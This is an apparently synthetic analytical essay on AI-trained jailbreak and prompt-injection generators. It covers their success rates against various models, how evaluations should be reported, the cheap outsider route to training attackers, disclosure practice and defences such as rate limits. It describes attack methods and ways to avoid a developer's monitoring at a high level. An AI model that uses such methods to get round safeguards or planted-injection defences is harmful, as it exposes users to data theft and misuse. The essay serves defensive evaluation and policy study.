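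Franco read a small random sample of unanimous verdicts. About a fifth of the confirmed replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then gave the harmful information anyway. Human reviewers have to read the whole reply because the opening can make a harmful reply look safe.

The study has a more serious gap at the previous stage, because the panel saw only the replies that the quick scorer flagged. Any harmful replies the scorer missed weren't counted. The scorer and the attacker both came from the Qwen family. The panel confirmed 33 successes in PAP's 7,826 attempts against Fable 5. If just 1% of the unflagged replies were also harmful, the true success rate would be about 1.4%, more than three times the reported 0.4%.

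People could detect missed successes by reading a small random sample of the unflagged replies. If they read 300 and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would put the share of harmful replies among all unflagged ones below 1%, with 95% confidence. Many studies check only the reported successes, which can't reveal the missed ones.

The same overlap appears in Skye and Eam's experiment, where one OpenAI model designed the safety training and another graded the results. Anvil likewise uses Claude to attack Claude. Claude also sorted the strategies, so it might have grouped unfamiliar human tactics with familiar ones. The 18 strategies that only people used show that an attacker from the target's own family can miss many strategies that people find.

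### Improving on one attack but not others

A model can become much safer against the attack its developer measures and remain weak against others. H4RM3L's fixed disguises succeeded in only 17 of 46,956 attempts against Fable 5, but TAP succeeded on 5% of the same requests. Testing only fixed disguises would have made the model look almost impossible to jailbreak.

After a model update, one attack's success rate can also fall while another's rises. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, TAP's success rate on child safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while PAP's overall success rate rose from 0.4% to 7.6%. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. But that doesn't explain the decrease on child safety requests, so the two versions probably have different weaknesses.

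Averages can hide differences between types of request. With TAP and PAP combined, requests involving psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7% of requests succeeded, and Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, at 21.7%. A company choosing a model for a particular use would learn more from these figures than from the overall ranking.

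Anthropic's work on protecting hidden reasoning shows a similar gap between fixed tests and real use. As 智东西 reports, the share of fixed attack requests that got past the classifier fell from 31.5% to 0.4% as the defences improved. In real traffic, the success rate of extraction attempts fell from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1, but only from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5. The fixed test correctly showed an improvement but overstated how well Opus 5 was protected in practice. Anthropic made other changes during the same period, so the improvement can't all be attributed to Anvil.

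To detect uneven progress, developers need to test every release against several families of attack, including attacks that adapt to the target, and report the results for each family separately. Real traffic is also a valuable check because the developer doesn't choose the attacks, but the developer can count only the attacks it recognises.

### What an evaluation report should state

A success rate is hard to use without a definition of success. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported breaking 11. Anthropic counted only two of these, because its rule required the protected model to carry out every step itself. In the other nine, the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Their success rate was therefore 9% instead of 50%. Anvil met Anthropic's rule in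 all 24 combinations, each within three and a half hours.

The strict rule is right for measuring how well a particular model's safeguards work. But criminals can combine models, so the experts' original count is relevant to public risk. A report should make clear whether it is measuring the model's safeguards or public risk.

An evaluation should also describe how serious the successful attacks were. A jailbreak may produce one mildly unpleasant reply or a wide range of dangerous help, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing this difference. Until one exists, evaluators can at least report what kind of help the target model gave and how many different requests the same method worked on.

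The other essentials concern the conditions of the test:

- **The attacker:** which model it started from, how the evaluators trained it, and whether the target learned from its attacks. The report should include an untrained attacker's results for comparison.
- **Its access:** whether it could see the target's reasoning, the classifiers' scores or a description of the defence.
- **Its budget:** how many prompts it could send for each goal, and how many goals it had broken at several points along the way. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them, so a test that stopped at 500 messages would have missed most of the successes against the protected model.
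- **The judge:** how often it made each kind of mistake on a human-labelled sample that included replies it had passed as safe.
- **The target:** the exact version and the safeguards around it, along with how often it refused harmless requests.
- **The results:** the number of separate goals, the success rate for each category, and an upper limit wherever the attacker never succeeded.

For example, a report might describe a test in which a held-out attacker made up to 100 attempts at each of 300 randomly chosen goals. The target was the released model with all its safeguards on, and people who read the replies found no successes. By the rule of three, readers could conclude with 95% confidence that this attacker, with the same budget, would achieve no more than about 1% of similar goals. Evaluators can publish all of this without including any working prompts.

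## What the technique gives to attackers

If a developer can train an attack generator without paying people to label its results, so can a criminal. In the 2022 Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues warned more generally that each step from prompting to RLHF to AI feedback makes it easier to train a model that behaves as its creator intends, including a harmful one. They thought the supervised stage of their method might be especially accessible, because it doesn't require efficient reinforcement learning on large models.

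"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that if people no longer have to read a model's replies to train it, a developer may release it without having looked closely at how it behaves. The paper also names a benefit, that developers might no longer need "an army of human red teamers" to do unpleasant work.

The warning was about training models in general, but it applies strongly to attack generators. A criminal who hired hundreds of people to label harmful text would spend a lot of money and risk exposure, and using an AI judge avoids both. Reinforcement learning has also become much more accessible since 2022.

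### What an outsider needs

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot at Radboud University. Training took 156 hours of computing on A100s, Nvidia chips released in 2020. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $310, not counting failed experiments or the researchers' time.

Outsiders already have some version of everything the method needs, though often a weaker version than a large company has.

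| Resource | What university researchers have used | What OpenAI used for GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Free models with 4 or 7 billion parameters | GPT-5.5, its best model at the time |
| Goals | Public benchmarks such as AgentDojo | Its own model-training tasks |
| Scoring | Programs and open judge models | Programs and model judges |
| Targets | Open models and paid access to commercial ones | Its own models, sometimes with inside information about their behaviour |
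| Computing | 156 GPU-hours for Slingshot | Roughly what it spends on reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model |

Money and software are therefore weak barriers to training a small attacker. It matters more whether such an attacker can beat a well-defended target.

### Small attackers and larger targets

Slingshot has 7 billion parameters and no tools of its own. It chats with an agent that is built on a 32-billion-parameter model, has access to private records, and can take actions such as sending money. Slingshot succeeds if it gets the agent to take an action the agent would normally refuse, and a program checks whether this happened. The researchers gave Slingshot no examples of successful attacks.

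An AI judge added a smaller reward for attempts with a coherent strategy. Without this reward, Slingshot's success rate on the hardest tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. The attacker could still learn most of what it needed from the program's check and the other parts of the reward.

The 67.0% is an average over 41 tasks that Slingshot hadn't trained on, with 100 attempts at each. The same model without training succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, even with instructions on how to behave as an attacker. But Nellessen and Kachman had picked these tasks because an untrained attacker succeeded at them at most 6% of the time, so the gap would probably be smaller on a random selection of tasks.

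The researchers then tested Slingshot on models it hadn't trained against. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on the same 41 tasks. The plain prompt gave the untrained attacker only the goal and the rules of the conversation, while the attack prompt added advice on strategy.

| Target | Untrained, plain prompt | Untrained, attack prompt | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
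| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 0.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not reported | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Training helped against Gemini, but much of Slingshot's success came from Gemini's own weakness. Slingshot succeeded twice as often as the untrained attacker with the attack prompt, but only about 15 percentage points more often than the untrained attacker with the plain prompt. With ten attempts per task, the untrained attacker with the plain prompt solves 58.3% of the tasks and Slingshot solves 76.6%.

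On the last three models, Slingshot did worse than the untrained attacker did with the attack prompt. It had apparently learned a style of attack that works on some models but makes others more likely to refuse. GPT-5 Nano refused 99.0% of Slingshot's attempts, compared with 61.6% when the untrained attacker used the attack prompt. None of these targets is a current leading model, and Claude 3 Haiku dates from 2024.

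Yin and colleagues reported further evidence of transfer in September 2026. Their attacker had 4 billion parameters, and its last training target was GPT-5.6 Terra. Without further training, it succeeded in 47.3% of test cases against GPT-6 Luna within ten attempts, while the untrained version succeeded in none. It also succeeded in 87.1% of cases against a Qwen model with SecOPD, a defence meant to withstand adaptive prompt injections.

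An attacker can also remain effective after the target is updated. Yin and colleagues continued the attacker's training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 until it succeeded in 82.3% of cases. Meta then reported that the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, was better at resisting prompt injections. Without further training, the same attacker succeeded in 73.9% of cases against the new version.

These rates would probably be lower in a real attack, because the attacker model was given the user's request and told where its text would appear. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually has to guess what the visiting agent is doing.

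Before these results, there was some reason to expect small attackers to fail. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that jailbreak success could be predicted from how capable the attacker and target were. The study measured capability by the share of questions each model answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. Its typical trend line was

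logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. When the two models have equal scores, the formula predicts a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 50% and the target 80%, the prediction falls to 4%, and if the scores are the other way round, it rises to 83%.

The untrained 4-billion-parameter attacker fits this pattern because it almost never succeeded against much stronger models, but the trained one doesn't seem to fit it. This doesn't refute the trend, since prompt injection is a different task from jailbreaking. But it suggests that a general test score is a poor guide to how dangerous a model with specialised training is.

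### Where outsiders get stuck

An outsider must first overcome the cold-start problem, which requires a series of gradually harder targets. Finding the right series takes experimentation, and a poor choice can waste a whole training run.

Cost is another obstacle. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded only occasionally against GPT-5.6 Sol, and they couldn't afford to train it against that model. A criminal group with more money could do so, though nobody has shown how much the success rate would rise.

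Training also sends the target many malicious prompts, which its developer may notice. Nellessen and Kachman argue that monitoring may not be enough, because an attacker can train on local hardware against an open model and contact the commercial target only when the attack is ready. Their Gemini result supports this. The evidence is weaker for better-defended models, since Slingshot failed against GPT-5 Nano.

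Yin and colleagues did succeed against stronger models, but their three training targets were all commercial OpenAI models. They used OpenAI's public API, the paid service through which programs send prompts to a model, so OpenAI had a chance to notice the training. They still completed all three stages. Monitoring can work only if someone acts on what it reveals, and it may be hard to tell a university experiment from a criminal one.

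OpenAI spent heavily on GPT-Red to find many kinds of weakness across its models. An outside attacker could spend less, because they may need only one weakness in one product. But OpenAI's spending does give it a good chance of finding and fixing the easier attacks first.

### How much training adds to search

Attackers don't have to train a model. Anvil, HackAgent and the search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* all found successful attacks by repeatedly trying and revising, without changing the attacking model's weights. For a criminal, training is worthwhile only if it improves on this method.

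The clearest test of what training adds comes from Chen and colleagues, who kept their feedback system but froze the attacker. Training almost doubled the success rate against GPT-5-nano, so search alone achieved more than half of the trained attacker's rate.

Other comparisons are less informative because they don't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of adapting after failed attempts. Across all of AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded in 58% of tests against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best fixed template, which can't adapt. Against GPT-5-nano, the figures were 11.49% and 1.6%.

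OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which had instructions to attack but no special training. Both attacked a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini to make it leak data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of the ten scenarios and used fewer tokens. This is the right comparison for measuring the value of training, but ten scenarios are too few to measure it precisely.

Training may matter more for speed than for finding attacks that search would miss. On the tasks each could solve on its original target, Slingshot needed an average of 1.3 attempts and the untrained attacker 52.3, a difference of about 51 per task. If training took 50,000 attempts, it would take about 980 tasks to save that many. Someone attacking one company would probably do better to search, whereas someone attacking thousands of users might benefit from training.

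Reusing published attacks takes even less effort. *Paper2Skill* (2026) describes a system that turns jailbreak papers into reusable tools for testing models, and acknowledges that this could make misuse easier. Published attacks vary a lot in how well they work. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a study for the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested 11 known kinds of attack on eight open models. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% with ordinary harmful requests to 18.65% with the attacks.

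Unsafe replies rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. Those three larger models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests. Known jailbreaks are therefore a bigger threat to small models, and an attacker who wants to break a well-defended model has more reason to search for new attacks or train a generator to write them.

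### Who gains more

Attackers can wait until a company releases its model, then choose a method that suits it. They may need only one success, while the company has to protect every user. Nellessen and Kachman find this imbalance worrying because a small team can train an attack model cheaply, but making the target model robust requires retraining on a huge scale.

The Muse Spark result is the strongest evidence that the technique helps attackers. After Meta improved its model, an old attacker still succeeded in nearly three-quarters of the test cases. A software company can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a language model may remain vulnerable to many rewordings of an attack.

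Defending against one threat may make another worse. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training against prompt injection, but Slingshot succeeded against it more than three times as often as against the original. The untrained attacker also did better against it, so the weakness isn't specific to Slingshot. Nellessen and Kachman ran the model without the separate input channel for untrusted text that its defence relies on, because many real products lack one. The result therefore isn't a fair test of the defence as designed.

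GPT-Red is the best evidence that the technique favors defenders. OpenAI could use it to attack its models before anyone else had access to them, inspect the failures and train on the attacks. GPT-Red could break nearly every model it was tested on up to GPT-5.5, but only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't improve a model this way before its release, and each improvement protects everyone who uses the new version.

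Attackers can still exploit a 0.05% success rate by making many attempts, since it amounts to one success in 2,000. A jailbreaker who sends thousands of prompts from one account is fairly easy to spot, but a prompt injection on a popular web page is harder to deal with because the attempts come from thousands of innocent users whose agents read the page.

On the current evidence, the technique seems to help a large developer more than it helps outsiders attacking that developer's best model, because the developer has early access to the model, more computing power and the ability to retrain it. Companies that use cheaper or older models and have no attack generator of their own are in a worse position. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in nearly every case against DeepSeek V4 Flash without training on it. Open models have a further disadvantage because attackers can practise on them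 in private and the developer can't force anyone to install a safer version.

### Keeping the attacker private

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, so that the public gets a more robust model without access to the attacker that helped train it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that the company will not release GPT-Red. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, writes that OpenAI considers it too dangerous to give anyone else access. In its own announcement, OpenAI is more restrained and writes of keeping malicious capabilities "out of the hands of adversarial actors".

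The decision not to release the model is reasonable. A model that can break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5 would be useful to criminals, since many products still run on older models. Releasing it would also solve their cold-start problem by giving them a strong starting point for training against newer models.

Because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-Red, outsiders can't repeat its tests. They have to rely on OpenAI's report that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and they can't find out whether it would do as well against another company's models. Yin and colleagues point out that OpenAI hasn't released the details of its training method either. Smaller developers also can't use GPT-Red to test their own products.

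Vetted access is a possible compromise. OpenAI offers security teams *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model announced in November 2026 that finds exploitable flaws in software, through a trusted-access programme. A similar programme for GPT-Red could let approved researchers send the model a target and see the results without receiving its weights. OpenAI would still decide who counts as trustworthy, and independent researchers without a well-known employer might struggle to qualify.

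### Withholding the attacks

Researchers often publish their findings without the attacks themselves. Maple and colleagues withhold the exact prompts, templates and code behind the MLCommons benchmark, but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to review. Keeping the test secret also prevents developers from training their models to pass it.

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that develop over several messages, also leaves out the prompts that worked and offers them to researchers on request. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) argues for protecting logs as well. Its attacker stores lessons from past attempts, and those records could be as useful to a criminal as the prompts.

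Withholding attack prompts does much less to prevent misuse if the generator is public. Nellessen and Kachman decided not to publish successful attacks on commercial models, but they planned to release Slingshot's weights and code. Anyone with the weights could generate new attacks in minutes. Yin and colleagues published their code, which a skilled outsider could use to try to repeat the training. For this technique, the trained weights are the most sensitive item, followed by the code and training details, then individual prompts.

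Keeping attacks secret makes research harder to check. An AI judge may have counted failed attacks as successes, and outsiders can't tell without reading the prompts and replies. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) withholds its attack details but acknowledges that secrecy is a poor defence, because it leaves people unprepared and slows work on safeguards. Delaying publication would reduce this problem if the developer used the time to fix the weakness.

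### Telling the developer first

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about how to disclose flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes the two main positions. Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw to force the company to act. Supporters of responsible disclosure tell the company privately and allow time for a fix before publishing.

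Private disclosure works well when a single company can fix the flaw. After GPT-Red broke into the office vending machine, OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and testing of new safeguards began. But a learned attack may work on models from six companies, none of which can fix it with a simple patch. The researcher then has to contact all of them and decide how long to wait before publishing.

Researchers also disagree about when they need to notify the companies whose models they attack. The *ADVERSA* study attacked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without notifying them, on the grounds that its methods were already well known. That is defensible for a familiar role-play trick, but a generator can turn a familiar idea into a much more reliable attack. Yin and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they used synthetic tasks in isolated test environments, but they don't mention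 contacting the companies whose models they broke.

Private disclosure delays outside researchers and takes some control away from them. A company may dispute the finding or take months to respond, and a rival team may publish in the meantime.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A shared severity scale could help researchers decide which findings to report privately and how urgently a company should respond. Anthropic published an early draft in 2026, covering jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

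- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores. For example, a jailbreak that found the Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

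A public attack generator could raise three of the scores by making a technique work on more tasks, reducing the skill needed to use it and making it available to anyone. But the draft rates individual jailbreaks, so evaluators would need another way to rate a generator that can produce thousands of them. The draft also doesn't cover prompt injections that make an agent send someone's money to a stranger.

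The scale also makes things harder for outside researchers, who may need expert knowledge and some dangerous output to prove that a jailbreak deserves a high score. Anthropic accepts reports through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, but set Fable 5's safeguards to block hacking, red-teaming and bug bounty work. This keeps honest security researchers from using a powerful tool for that work. Anthropic said the block would continue until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

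### Limiting repeated queries

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, so a company could slow attackers down by limiting how often one customer can send suspicious prompts. This limit should work best when the attacker has to train against the company's model. It would do little if the attacker trains against an open model and sends only a few finished attacks to the company's. A determined group could also spread its queries over many accounts.

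The same limits would hinder legitimate testing. Yin and colleagues made 5,600 attempts to evaluate a single model, which would take eight weeks at 100 attempts a day. By then the company might have released a new version. Researchers would also find it harder to compare models at 1,000 or 10,000 attempts, where some safeguards start to fail.

Vetted researchers could have higher limits in exchange for closer monitoring. Anthropic already combines classifiers with access controls and offline monitoring to detect misuse after it happens. Monitoring patterns of use seems more promising than a simple cap, because a training run tends to send many variations on the same goal. But a safety evaluation can look much the same, so the company would still need to know who is running it.

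### Export rules and official guidance

Existing export controls may apply to the release of attack generators. A 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and sensitive technology, brought intrusion software under export controls, as did the European Union's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes both as attempts to restrict exports of hacking software.

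Both rules predate trained attackers like Slingshot, and it isn't obvious how they would apply. A generator that makes an agent steal files resembles intrusion software in its purpose, but its output is ordinary text. A generator that only persuades a chatbot to write something offensive resembles intrusion software less. Someone planning to share trained weights across borders would need legal advice about the particular model.

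Official support for disclosure also comes mainly from software security. Anthropic cites the US government's view that the country nearly always benefits when people responsibly disclose new flaws they find. That view supports telling a developer about a weakness a generator has found, but it doesn't settle whether to publish the generator, which could keep finding new weaknesses after the developer fixes the first.
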